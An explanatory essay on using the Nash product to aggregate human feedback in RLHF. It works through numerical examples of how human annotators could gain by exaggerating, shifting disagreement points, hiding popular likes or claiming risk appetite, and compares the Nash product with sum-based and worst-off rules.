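# Strategic misreporting and duplicate identities when preferences are combined by the Nash product

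## How the Nash product turns feedback into a choice

Companies that build AI assistants adjust them using human judgments. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a program turns the comparisons into scores, and the model learns to give answers that score well. People disagree about what a good answer is, so somebody has to decide how to combine their judgments. One proposal uses a rule from bargaining theory, which multiplies together each person's gain from a candidate behaviour and chooses the behaviour with the largest product. Economists call this product the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who introduced it in 1950 for a bargain between two people. The rule relies on what people report about themselves, and anyone who cares about the result may have a reason to misreport.

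### The rule

The rule chooses a behaviour mix, which is a division of probability, or of cases, among the behaviours an AI system could show. For example, an assistant asked a medical question could answer it or refer the user to a doctor, and a mix of 70 to 30 means that it answers in 70% of cases. Formally, this is the same problem as dividing a fixed budget among public projects, as Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Funding Public Projects*. Much of what economists know about the rule comes from work on budgets.

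Each participant attaches a number, her utility, to every behaviour. Her utility for a mix is the average of these numbers, weighted by the mix's probabilities. For example, if she values behaviour A at 1 and behaviour B at 0, a mix of the two that shows A with probability p gives her utility p. A utility report is the list of numbers that the rule receives from her. Reports can be much cruder, as with an approval ballot, which only divides behaviours into liked and not liked and so amounts to a list of ones and zeros.

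The rule also needs a disagreement point for each participant, which is the utility she would have if no agreement came about. Write uᵢ for participant i's utility and dᵢ for her disagreement point. Among the mixes that leave everybody with a positive gain, the rule picks the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

The same mix maximises the sum of the logarithms, log(u₁ − d₁) + … + log(uₙ − dₙ), because the logarithm turns products into sums and increases with its argument. Programmers usually use this form. For example, the optimiser in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) minimises the negative of the sum.

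The logarithms also make it easier to see that the rule gives more weight to an improvement when it goes to someone who has gained little so far. A small improvement for participant i adds to the sum in proportion to 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ). Raising a person's gain from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the product by an eighth.

### Ten users and two behaviours

Suppose ten people use an assistant. Nine want only behaviour A and one wants only behaviour B. Each person values the behaviour they want at 1 and the other at 0, and all disagreement points are 0. If the assistant shows A with probability p and B otherwise, each of the nine has utility p and the tenth has 1 − p, so the Nash product is p⁹(1 − p). Its derivative is p⁸(9 − 10p), so the product is largest at p = 9/10. The assistant therefore shows B with probability 1/10, which is also the share of users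 who want it.

That match follows from a general guarantee, which Brandl and colleagues take from earlier work on participatory budgeting. If a given percentage of participants care only about a certain set of projects, the Nash product spends at least that percentage of the budget on the set. They also cite a 2002 result by Anna Bogomolnaia and co-authors that, among rules that apply some function f to each person's utility and maximise the sum, only the logarithm guarantees every like-minded group its proportional share. In outline, the reason is that when several groups each want only their own behaviour, the best mix makes group size times f′(share) equal across the groups. For the shares to be proportional to the sizes, whatever the sizes are, share times f′(share) must be constant, and the logarithm is the function that meets this condition.

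Two older rules give different answers in the example. The sum of utilities is 9p + (1 − p), or 1 + 8p, which is largest at p = 1, so B gets nothing. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person sets p = 1/2, so B gets half, and it would still get half if nine million people wanted A. The total utility of the ten users is 9 under the sum, 8.2 under the Nash product and 5 under the worst-off rule, so giving the minority a tenth lowers the total by only 0.8, compared with 4 for giving it half.

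The main reason for proposing the Nash product for systems with many users is that it is a compromise between average reward and minority protection. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates the tension between these goals in AI training to a classical divide between the economist John Harsanyi, who favoured the sum, and the philosopher John Rawls, who favoured protection. As *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (2026) explains, the n-th root of the product of n utilities is at least the smallest utility and at most their average. All three rules belong to one family of generalised averages with an adjustable exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, the limit at 0 gives the Nash product, and the limit at minus infinity gives the worst-off person's utility. The neighbouring rules do not guarantee honest reporting either. In a two-person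 example in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one annotator raises her own utility under the worst-off rule from 1/2 to 3/4 with a false report.

The disagreement point deserves scrutiny. Two firms that fail to agree go back to their separate businesses, but it is much less clear what the users of an assistant fall back on. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sets it at the worst response each party could receive to the prompt, and mentions the behaviour of a reference model as an alternative. In the ten-user example, the first option gives the zeros used above. The second can leave nothing to bargain over. If the reference model already shows A and B half the time each, any shift towards A makes the tenth user worse off by exactly as much as it benefits each of the others, and no mix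 improves on the fallback for everybody.

Small errors in the fallback also matter. If everyone's disagreement point is set at −c instead of 0, the best mix in the example with ten users and two behaviours becomes p = 0.9 + 0.8c. At c = 1/8 the minority's share has fallen from 0.1 to zero, and the rule chooses the same mix as maximizing the sum. In a later revision of their paper, Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and warn that different constants may lead to different policies, as they do in this example.

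### From comparisons to utilities

Annotators, the people who rate or compare AI outputs for training, usually say which of two answers they prefer rather than writing down utilities. To turn these choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score r and a person prefers answer y to answer z with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). If the two scores are equal, she is equally likely to pick either answer. If y scores 1 higher, she picks it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, about 88%. A program then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If it does this separately for each person, or at least keeps track of who made each choice, the fitted scores can serve as utility reports. A participant can then misreport by choosing the answer she likes less. Because the model uses only differences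 between scores, the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. Anyone who wants to compute a Nash product from such data therefore has to set the zero by assumption, as *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) does.

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single score to each answer. This is itself a way of combining preferences, though perhaps nobody chose it as one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that in the ideal case the pooled scores rank answers as the Borda count does, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. With the ten users, A beats B in 90% of comparisons, so its score is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. The trained model's behaviour then depends on how strongly the developer optimises for the scores. If the starting model shows both behaviours equally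 often, one setting of the strength parameter gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, which is also the Nash mix. Tripling the strength gives odds of 729 to 1.

Pooling can also hide a good compromise. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, half the population values A at 1, B at 0 and a third option C at slightly less than 1, while the other half swaps the values of A and B. Every pairwise comparison in the pooled data is even, so the three options get equal scores, and a model that picks among them at random gives people an average utility of less than 2/3. Keeping the two halves' utilities separate shows that C is nearly perfect for everyone. The Nash product then selects C with certainty, because C yields almost 1, while an even lottery between A and B yields 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

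### Proposals and practice

In 2024, Zhong and colleagues built a method around this idea. It estimates a reward function for each party, with a range of error around it. It then evaluates each policy (a map from prompts to responses) by its Nash product under the least favourable rewards within that range, and keeps the policy that scores highest. They prove that the loss from limited data shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per party. The 2024 version multiplies the gains prompt by prompt and gives one fixed response to each prompt. In the case of the ten users, A and B each leave somebody with zero gain, so both products are zero and the rule cannot choose between them. The later revision averages each party's reward over all prompts before multiplying, so a policy can favour A on some prompts and B on others. In its simulations, which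 use 24 artificial parties and nine possible actions, the method comes closer to the best attainable Nash product than a pooled reward model does.

Later work has mostly addressed related problems. Xiong and Singh treat the wider family with the adjustable exponent and break the optimisation into a series of weighted sums, so that a developer need not retrain the model whenever the exponent changes. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use the family to decide whose preferences to ask about when human labels are scarce. One of their settings is logarithmic, but their main tests use others, and "utility" in their paper measures how accurately the training labels capture a person's preferences, not how much she likes the resulting behaviour. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses Nash bargaining to set weights while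 training a language model, but the bargaining is between training objectives rather than people.

The closest thing to a practical use is an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Software sorted the voters into two groups by their voting patterns, and each principle's score was the product of the two groups' estimated rates of agreement. The best-scoring principles, down to a cut-off of about 0.72, went into the text on which the team trained a model. A principle with 86% agreement in both groups passes with a score of 0.74, while one with 100% and 72% has the same average agreement but just misses the cut-off. Like the Nash product, this score penalises leaving one side out.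 However, it rates each statement separately and does not divide anything between competing behaviours.

None of these works reports an assistant in public use whose mix of behaviours is chosen by the Nash product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the link between several related proposals and social choice theory as still "preprint-level rather than settled practice", and the Nash product is no better established. Evidence about cheating under the rule therefore has to come mainly from theory and from the rule's other uses.

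Despite its name, "Nash learning from human feedback" does not use the Nash product. It uses the Nash equilibrium of a game, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) defines it as a contest in which two policies compete to produce the response that the population prefers, and training looks for the equilibrium policy. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the method separately from the bargaining methods. This separation is right because, among the ten users, always showing A wins 90% of comparisons against B, so the equilibrium is to show A every time and the minority gets nothing.

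Under the Nash product, the minority gets its tenth if all ten users report honestly and each takes part under only one identity. A participant who wants more than her honest share can try three things. She can rescale her report, multiplying all her utilities by the same number so that everything seems to matter more to her. She can change its content, for instance by hiding that she likes a behaviour popular enough to do well without her support. Or she can duplicate herself, taking part under several identities so that her gain enters the product more than once.

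## Exaggerating everything at once: what scale invariance cancels

A participant who exaggerates everything by the same factor gains nothing under the Nash product. Suppose participant 1 multiplies all her reported utilities by a positive number c. Her disagreement point is her utility for some outcome, so it is also multiplied by c, and her gain from any mix goes from u₁ − d₁ to cu₁ − cd₁ = c(u₁ − d₁). This multiplies every mix's product by c, so the same mix still has the largest product.

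This property is called scale invariance. In the logarithmic form of the rule, multiplying her scores by c adds log c to the total of every mix, so their order doesn't change. The argument doesn't depend on what people are bargaining over. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) states the same property for dividing a resource such as land.

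### The same lie under three rules

When people report their preferences through comparisons, they exaggerate by choosing their preferred option more often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between a user's scores for A and B is the logarithm of her odds of choosing A. A user who chooses A 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1 and a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. If she exaggerates by choosing A 95% of the time, her odds rise to 19 to 1 and her gap to ln 19, or about 2.94, which is about 2.7 times as large.

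Suppose she faces two users who each prefer B 75% of the time. If the developer maximises the sum of utilities and she answers honestly, B wins by 2.20 to 1.10. If she instead claims to prefer A 95% of the time, A wins by 2.94 to 2.20, and her exaggeration overrules the other two users. Under the Nash product, with each user's zero set at the behaviour that user likes less, her gain is 1.10p if she is honest and 2.94p if she exaggerates, where p is the probability of A. Each of the others gains 1.10(1 − p). The product is largest at p = 1/3 in both cases.

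Under the sum, this has no natural limit. A user who picks A in 99 out of 100 comparisons has a gap of 4.60, and for one who picks it every time, the best-fitting gap is infinite. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the condition that rules out infinite gaps. The graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other. If a user never picks B, no chain leads from B to any other answer, so in practice the developer has to cap the scores.

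*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proves that a single dishonest annotator can push the average utility of a sum-based method close to zero when nearly the maximum was attainable. She does this by reporting a strong preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about, including her. This lie changes the content of her report as well as its scale, so scale invariance alone would not cancel it.

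Under the rule that helps the worst-off person, people can gain by understating all their utilities. Aziz and Brown (2020), in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, note that under a close relative of this rule, an agent who scales her utilities down becomes the one who matters most. In the example with nine users for A and one for B, suppose the tenth user says that B is worth only 0.1 to her. The worst-off rule then sets A's share p equal to 0.1(1 − p), so p = 1/11 and B's share rises from 1/2 to 10/11. Under the Nash product, B's share stays at 1/10.

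### Moving the zero

The invariance covers only multiplication. Take two users with utilities p and 1 − p and disagreement points of 0, so that the rule gives p = 1/2. If user 1 claims a fallback worth 0.5, the rule maximises (p − 0.5)(1 − p) and gives p = 0.75. If she instead admits to 0.5 of utility that she has whatever the assistant does, and her disagreement point stays at 0, the rule maximises (p + 0.5)(1 − p) and gives p = 0.25. Her preference for A over B is equally strong in all three cases, yet her share varies by a factor of three.

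If the other user stays honest, claiming a fallback of d gives her (1 + d)/2, so she can get as close to 1 as she likes. If both claim fallbacks above 0.5, no mix gives both more than they claimed, and the rule has nothing to choose from.

A lone dissenter gains most from overstating a fallback. With ten users, if the only one who wants B claims a fallback of d, B's share is 0.1 + 0.9d, so a claim of 0.5 raises it from 0.1 to 0.55. If one of the nine who want A makes the same claim, B's share falls only from 0.1 to about 0.089. That user already gets 0.9, well above the claimed fallback, whereas the dissenter's claim can be met only by shifting the whole mix toward B.

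A developer who asks two people for their real fallbacks may be limited in how the answers can be used. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) considers two players whose fallbacks are each private and whose efficient outcomes lie on a straight line, as they do with p and 1 − p. It proves that if a procedure always reaches an efficient agreement, and honesty is a best response to honesty, then a player's expected utility cannot depend on her fallback. This differs from ordinary bargaining theory, where, as the paper points out, all the major solutions move the outcome in a player's favour, or at least not against her, when her disagreement payoff rises.

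The reason is easiest to see when the two fallbacks are statistically independent. An efficient procedure never ends in disagreement, so a person values its possible results the same way whether their fallback is good or poor. If claiming a good fallback brought a better result, people with poor fallbacks would claim one too. Van Damme and Lang extend the result to correlated fallbacks, provided every combination of them is possible. It can fail with three or more players whose fallbacks are correlated, or if the procedure sometimes ends in disagreement. An assistant's developer is unlikely to want to let bargaining break down just to keep people honest, so it seems better not to ask people about their fallbacks.

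### Why comparisons don't contain the zero

Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons can't learn the fallback, because the model uses only differences between scores. The three reports in the two-user example would produce identical data on A and B, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the zero point of the scores is also arbitrary for each prompt separately.

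Statisticians choose the zero point by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) lists two common choices, making all scores sum to zero or setting one chosen item's score to zero. Either works for ranking, but the first doesn't work for a Nash product. A user who prefers A to B by 2.94 would get scores of +1.47 for A and −1.47 for B, so her gain is positive only if p exceeds 1/2. The gain of a user who prefers B is positive only if p is below 1/2, so no mix gives both users a positive gain.

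Allowing negative gains in the product would be worse. If one mix gives two users gains of −3 each and another gives them −1 each, the products are 9 and 1, so the rule would pick the mix that hurts both more. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions where every option is a cost to somebody, such as where to put a landfill. It warns against treating costs as negative utilities, because the usual link between the largest Nash product and a fair outcome no longer holds. Feedback that consists mainly of harm ratings would raise the same problem.

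The other convention, setting one item's score to zero, amounts to choosing a disagreement point. If the item is a refusal, each user's utility for an answer becomes the amount by which she prefers it to a refusal. This requires her to compare refusals with other answers on each kind of prompt. *ResponseRank* illustrates the general problem with annotators who compare poems only with poems and code only with code, which gives no basis for comparing utilities across the two. Errors in the zeros of single prompts matter only through their average if the developer averages each user's utility over prompts before multiplying, but each error matters separately if the developer takes the product prompt by prompt.

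### Who can influence the fallback

Who can cheat depends on which fallback the developer chooses. The options include a refusal, the current model, each user's worst option, and random behaviour.

The developer writes the text of a refusal, but its value to each user comes from her own answers, so it is not a neutral fallback. A user who wants A can raise her fallback by choosing the refusal over B more often than she honestly would. In the two-user example, if she makes a refusal that is worthless to her appear to be worth 0.5, A's share rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A user who really prefers the refusal to B, perhaps because B offends her, would produce the same data.

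Users cannot exaggerate this way when the fallback is the current model, as long as the model's behaviour is a mix of the behaviours on the list. If the model shows A 80% of the time, a user who values A at 1 and B at 0 has a fallback of 0.8, and she cannot inflate it separately. But this fallback also preserves past influence. When two groups have opposite wishes, any change from the current model that helps one hurts the other, so a group that captured one round of training keeps its share in the next.

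People who expect the current model to serve as the fallback also have a reason to influence it beforehand. Nash analysed this behaviour in 1953, in what is now called the threat game. Players first choose what they will do if talks fail, then receive the bargain based on those choices. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that a player can be worse off under this bargain than at a Nash equilibrium of the game.

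The first version of Zhong and colleagues' method used each party's worst option as the zero point. A user therefore can't claim a fallback above her own lowest score, and whoever draws up the list of candidate behaviours gains influence instead.

Random behaviour means showing each candidate equally often. Aziz and Brown examine this fallback for the case where n people divide n items and each must receive one unit in total. Scaling or shifting a report has no effect there, because it changes the utility and the fallback alike, but a person can still gain by pretending to like more items than she does. In their example, agents 1 and 2 like only the first of five items, agents 3 and 4 like only the second, and agent 5 likes the other three. Honest reports give agent 2 half of the first item. If she claims to like the second item too, her fallback rises from 1/5 to 2/5, so the rule gives her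 11/20 of the first item and a tenth of the second, which she doesn't want. Her true utility rises from 1/2 to 11/20. The gain is small, but the reports contain only ones and zeros, and Aziz and Brown note that the Nash product with a zero fallback is strategyproof for dividing items when reports take that form.

Random behaviour also depends on how the developer lists the options. If the list includes A twice, in slightly different wordings, and B once, random behaviour shows A two thirds of the time. When two users have opposite wishes, the extra wording then determines the outcome.

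Each of the four possible fallbacks is open to manipulation by someone. A developer who trusts the list of candidates more than the annotators has good reason to use the worst option as the fallback, since an annotator then has no direct way to raise hers.

### Zero as a veto

A product is zero if any factor is zero. When the rule can mix behaviours, this protects everyone who values at least one option by ensuring they end up with positive utility, a result included in Cookson and colleagues' review of the theory. When the rule must pick a single behaviour, the same feature gives each participant a veto. Suppose nine users value A at 1 and B at 0.01, while the tenth reports 0 for A and 1 for B. The product is 0 for A and 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁸, for B, so B wins. If one of the nine then reports 0 for B, both products are zero and the options tie.

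Mixing removes most of this power. With the same reports, the best mix shows B about 10% of the time, roughly what the dissenter would get if the others valued B at 0. But the result is still sensitive to reports near zero. Suppose the other nine value B at 0 and the dissenter really values A at 0.1. If she reports this truthfully, the best mix is p = 1 and she gets no B, so her utility is 0.1. If she rounds her 0.1 down to 0, the best mix shows B a tenth of the time and her true utility is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. She nearly doubles her utility by changing her report one step on a scale from 0 to 10. I don't expect honest annotators to be that precise either, so some of the minority's share would depend on noise.

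### Floors, caps and normalised scales

Developers may want to keep utilities away from zero because the logarithm of zero is undefined and they rarely want one person to have a veto. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) study this problem for public projects that a city either builds or doesn't, where every feasible choice may leave someone with nothing. They add a constant to each person's utility before taking the logarithm, and prove that the result comes close to a strong standard of fairness towards groups. Their version keeps scale invariance because they first rescale each person's utilities so that her favourite project counts as 1, which makes the constant a fixed fraction of her own scale.

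Without that first step, exaggeration again helps the user who does it. Suppose the two users have utilities p and 1 − p, user 1 multiplies her report by c, and 0.1 is then added to both reports. The rule maximises (cp + 0.1)(1.1 − p), which gives p = 0.55 − 0.05/c. An honest report gives her 0.5, a tenfold exaggeration gives her 0.545, and no exaggeration gives her more than 0.55. With a constant of 1 instead of 0.1, p = 1 − 1/(2c), so doubling her report gives her 0.75 and a tenfold exaggeration gives her 0.95. The larger the constant is relative to the utilities, the more the rule behaves like a sum. Replacing every utility below 0.1 with 0.1 has a similar effect, because the floor shrinks relative to an exaggerated report.

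This matters for the method closest to the proposal. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues 2024, revised version) adds a constant to all rewards and requires it to exceed the largest possible size of a reward's learned part, so the constant is never small.

Suppose the constant is 2 and one party prefers behaviour A 75% of the time, while the other prefers behaviour B 75% of the time. Each party's learned scores are then +0.55 for its preferred behaviour and −0.55 for the other. If the method divides similar prompts between A and B, an even split gives the largest product. If the first party instead reports preferring A 95% of the time, its scores become +1.47 and −1.47, and showing A on every prompt gives the largest product. This does not contradict Zhong and colleagues' theorems, which assume honest feedback. Their limit on the size of the learned scores also limits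 exaggeration, but the exaggerated scores in this example are within it.

Caps can also make exaggeration backfire. Suppose user 1 values A at 1, a compromise C at 0.4 and B at 0, while user 2 values B at 1, C at 0.4 and A at 0. With honest reports, the rule alternates evenly between A and B, which is worth 0.5 to each user. Now suppose user 1 multiplies all her values by 2.5 and the software caps the results at 1. Her reported values for A and C are then both 1, so the rule shows C five times out of six and B otherwise. Her true utility falls to 1/3.

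Range normalisation avoids both problems. For each user, the developer subtracts her lowest utility from all her utilities and divides by the difference between her highest and lowest, so her worst option scores 0 and her best scores 1. Multiplying her report by a positive number or adding a constant to it then changes nothing. Under a Nash product only the subtraction matters, because dividing all of a user's utilities by the same number doesn't affect which option wins. Under a sum the division is essential, and economists call the resulting rule relative utilitarianism. It stops uniform exaggeration but still allows other lies. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* analyses the rule as a game in which people choose what utility functions to report.

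The drawback is that the outcome depends on which options are listed, including ones that nobody wants. Suppose the two users with opposite tastes are also offered an insulting answer D. User 1 dislikes D as much below B as B is below A, while user 2 finds D exactly as bad as A. D is worse than B for both, so the rule will never show it. But user 1's normalised utilities are now 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for D, and the rule maximises (0.5 + 0.5p)(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0. A's share has dropped from half to nothing because the list contains an answer that user 1 hates. She can restore it to half by falsely rating D level with B, which misstates how she compares the answers rather than how strongly she feels about all of them.

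## Changing the content of a report: shifted intensities, hidden likes and claimed appetite for risk

Multiplying all of a user's numbers by the same positive factor doesn't change the mix that the Nash product selects, but changing their proportions can. A user can therefore shift the mix in her favour by misstating how much one behaviour matters to her relative to another, or by leaving a behaviour off her list of likes. Most successful lies make her look less satisfied than she is, because the rule gives more weight to people who have gained little.

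### Understating what one will win anyway

Suppose two users want opposite things on two of an assistant's settings, S (say, whether it adds warnings to its answers) and T (whether it uses slang). User 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on S and 0.2 on T, while user 2 puts 0.4 on S and 0.6 on T. The rule can divide the cases for each setting between them. If user 1 gets her way on S in a share s of cases and on T in a share t, her utility is 0.8s + 0.2t and user 2's is 0.4(1 − s) + 0.6(1 − t). Both disagreement points are 0.

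With honest reports, user 1 gets all of S and user 2 gets all of T, so their utilities are 0.80 and 0.60. The rule gives user 1 none of T because moving a little of it to her would raise the logarithm of her utility at a rate of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 but lower the logarithm of user 2's at a rate of 0.6/0.6 = 1.

Now suppose user 1 claims weights of 0.41 and 0.59. By her report, S alone gives her only 0.41, so receiving a little of T would raise the logarithm of her utility at a rate of 0.59/0.41, or about 1.44, which is faster than user 2's would fall. The rule therefore gives her a share t of T, chosen to maximise (0.41 + 0.59t) × 0.6(1 − t), so t = 0.18/1.18, or about 0.153. She keeps all of S because her claimed ratio of S to T is still slightly higher than user 2's. Her true utility rises from 0.80 to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.153, or about 0.83. User 2's falls from 0.60 to 0.51, so he loses about three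 times as much as she gains.

A user can gain by understating her weight on what she will win anyway, but only if she understates it by the right amount. If user 1 claims any weight on S between 0.5 and 1, she gets the same result as she would by being honest. Between 0.5 and 0.4, each further reduction gives her a little more of T. Below 0.4, her claimed ratio of S to T is lower than user 2's, so S goes to him. With a claim of 0.39, she gets five sixths of T and none of S, and her true utility falls to 0.17.

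Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed misreports by two people dividing several goods under a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's.

### Hiding a popular like

People can tell a similar lie with approval ballots, which don't record intensities. Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, define free-riding as untruthfully opposing a candidate that is certain to win. The liar still gets the candidate she likes, because enough others vote for it, and a rule designed to be fair compensates her for apparently not liking it.

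Five voters each like some of three behaviours, x, y₁ and y₂. Their honest ballots are {x, y₁}, {x, y₂}, {x}, {x} and {y₁, y₂}. With these ballots, the Nash product gives x a probability of 0.740 and y₁ and y₂ 0.130 each, so the first voter's utility is 0.870. If she reports only {y₁}, x gets 0.6, y₁ gets 0.4 and y₂ gets 0. Her utility rises to 1 because the assistant then always shows a behaviour she likes.

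| True ballot | Utility if all are honest | Utility after the first voter's lie |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y₁} (the liar) | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| {x, y₂} | 0.870 | 0.600 |
| {x} (two voters) | 0.740 each | 0.600 each |
| {y₁, y₂} | 0.260 | 0.400 |

The ballots follow a pattern from a proof by Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*. In larger electorates with the same pattern, the liar's gain approaches a factor of two, which they show is the limit. Their paper also gives a condition for checking the numbers. If uᵢ is voter i's utility under the Nash mix and vᵢ is her utility under any other mix, then the sum of vᵢ/uᵢ over all n voters is at most n.

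If the other mix always shows a single behaviour, that behaviour's approvers get utility 1 from that mix and everyone else gets 0, so the sum of 1/uᵢ over the approvers is at most n. The sum is exactly n for any behaviour that the Nash mix shows with positive probability, because none of these sums exceeds n and their average, weighted by the Nash mix's probabilities, is n.

With honest ballots, the sum for x is 2/0.870 + 2/0.740 = 5, and the sums for y₁ and y₂ are each 1/0.870 + 1/0.260 = 5. After the lie, the reported utilities are 0.4 for the first and last voters and 0.6 for the other three. The sums for x and y₁ are still 5 (3/0.6 and 2/0.4), but the sum for y₂ is 1/0.6 + 1/0.4, or about 4.17, so y₂ drops out. The last voter likes both y₁ and y₂, so the liar no longer has to share that voter's support with y₂.

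Free-riding can occur without mixing. Lackner and colleagues study groups that make several separate decisions and try to satisfy everyone to some extent across them. One of their rules gives a voter a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s when s decisions go her way. This sum grows like the logarithm of s, so the rule is closely related to the Nash product.

A shortened version of one of their elections has four voters and two decisions. Everyone likes a in the first decision. In the second, voters 1 and 2 want b, while voters 3 and 4 want c. If everyone votes honestly, b and c tie, and we can suppose c wins the tie. If voter 1 instead denies liking a, then a still wins the first decision, but the total score is 4.5 with b and 4 with c, so she gets b as well.

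Lackner and colleagues prove that every rule in the two families they study can be manipulated this way, except the one that maximises the sum of utilities. That rule treats each decision separately, so a false vote on one doesn't affect the others. With exaggeration, by contrast, the sum was the vulnerable rule.

The rule that helps the worst-off person can reward free-riding where the Nash product does not. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) gives an example in which agent 1 likes behaviours a and b, agent 2 likes only b and agent 3 likes only c. The rule shows b and c half the time each. If agent 1 hides her liking for b, it shows all three behaviours equally often, and her utility rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Under the Nash product, her utility is 2/3 whether or not she lies.

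Their paper also considers barring people from what they claim to dislike. A club, for example, could keep members out of meetings they said they couldn't attend. In the example with five voters, this would leave the liar with 0.4 instead of 1. Such exclusion makes the worst-off rule, with ties broken in favour of the next worst-off, immune to lies, but Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that it doesn't do the same for the Nash product. Exclusion would also be hard to apply to an assistant that behaves the same way for everyone.

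### Claiming an appetite for risk

So far the rule could mix behaviours, and a user's utility for a mix was an average of her utilities for its parts. Some settings, such as how readily an assistant refuses requests, may need one fixed position for everybody. The positions here run from 0 to 1. User 1 wants the highest position and user 2 the lowest, and their true utilities at position p are p and 1 − p. User 1 has no reason to lie about how she ranks the positions, but she can misstate how quickly her utility rises between them.

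Suppose she reports pᵃ for some positive a, while user 2 honestly reports 1 − p. The rule maximises pᵃ(1 − p). Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives a/p = 1/(1 − p), so p = a/(1 + a). An honest report (a = 1) gives p = 1/2. If she claims a = 2, the dial moves to 2/3. The rule then maximises p × p × (1 − p), the same product as if she took part under two identities and reported honestly under both.

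Economists interpret the curvature of a utility function as an attitude to risk. A person whose utility is p² values a coin toss between the two ends of the dial at 1/2, but the middle position at only 1/4, so she prefers the toss. If her utility is the square root of p, she values the middle at about 0.71 and prefers it to the toss.

The second kind of report does badly. With a = 1/2 the dial stops at 1/3, because user 1 already appears to have 58% of her maximum utility there and moving it further would add little. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates a general theorem from 1981 by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler. A bargainer who is more averse to every risk than another gets less than the other would against any given opponent.

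Rausser and Simon also show that this result depends on her attitude to bad outcomes. The rule responds to the elasticity of her reported utility at the agreement, which is the percentage by which that utility rises when her share rises by 1%. Suppose user 1 reports 2p up to the middle of the dial and 1 everywhere above it, as if she didn't care about going beyond the middle. The rule still sets p = 1/2, as it does for an honest report, because the flat part lies beyond the agreement. Rausser and Simon prove that one bargainer can be more averse than another to all gambles except those involving very bad outcomes, and still do better against every opponent.

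A developer can stop people from claiming an appetite for risk by accepting only concave reports, whose slope never increases as p rises. For a concave report that starts at zero, the slope at p is at most the average slope between 0 and p, so its elasticity is at most 1. A straight line from zero has elasticity 1 everywhere, so it is the most aggressive report the developer allows. It gives p = 1/2 against the honest user 2.

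Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed this case for two people dividing one good. According to Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, they found that claiming to be risk-neutral is best whatever the other person reports.

Requiring concave reports limits how far a user can lie, but lying can still benefit her. If user 1's true utility is the square root of p, she gets 1/3 by reporting it honestly and 1/2 by reporting a linear utility, so her true utility rises from about 0.58 to 0.71. Gómez objects that people who negotiate privately have no reason to limit themselves to concave claims. He accepts the requirement when an arbitrator collects the reports, as a developer would here.

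Lotteries also prevent the gain. Suppose user 1 reports p² and the developer lets the rule randomize between dial positions. At the fixed position of 2/3, the product of the reported utilities is 4/9 × 1/3, or about 0.15. A coin toss between the two ends gives each user an average reported utility of 1/2 and a product of 0.25, so the rule selects the toss. User 1's true utility is then 1/2 on average, the same as if she had been honest, though the assistant's dial is now always at one end or the other.

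No other report would do better, as long as she rates no position below her fallback. Gómez credits Sobel with finding that, in a two-person bargain where the possible pairs of reported utilities form a convex set, the Nash product gives each person at least half of their reported maximum. Lotteries make the set convex. User 2's maximum is 1, so he keeps at least 1/2, and the average position of the dial can't exceed 1/2.

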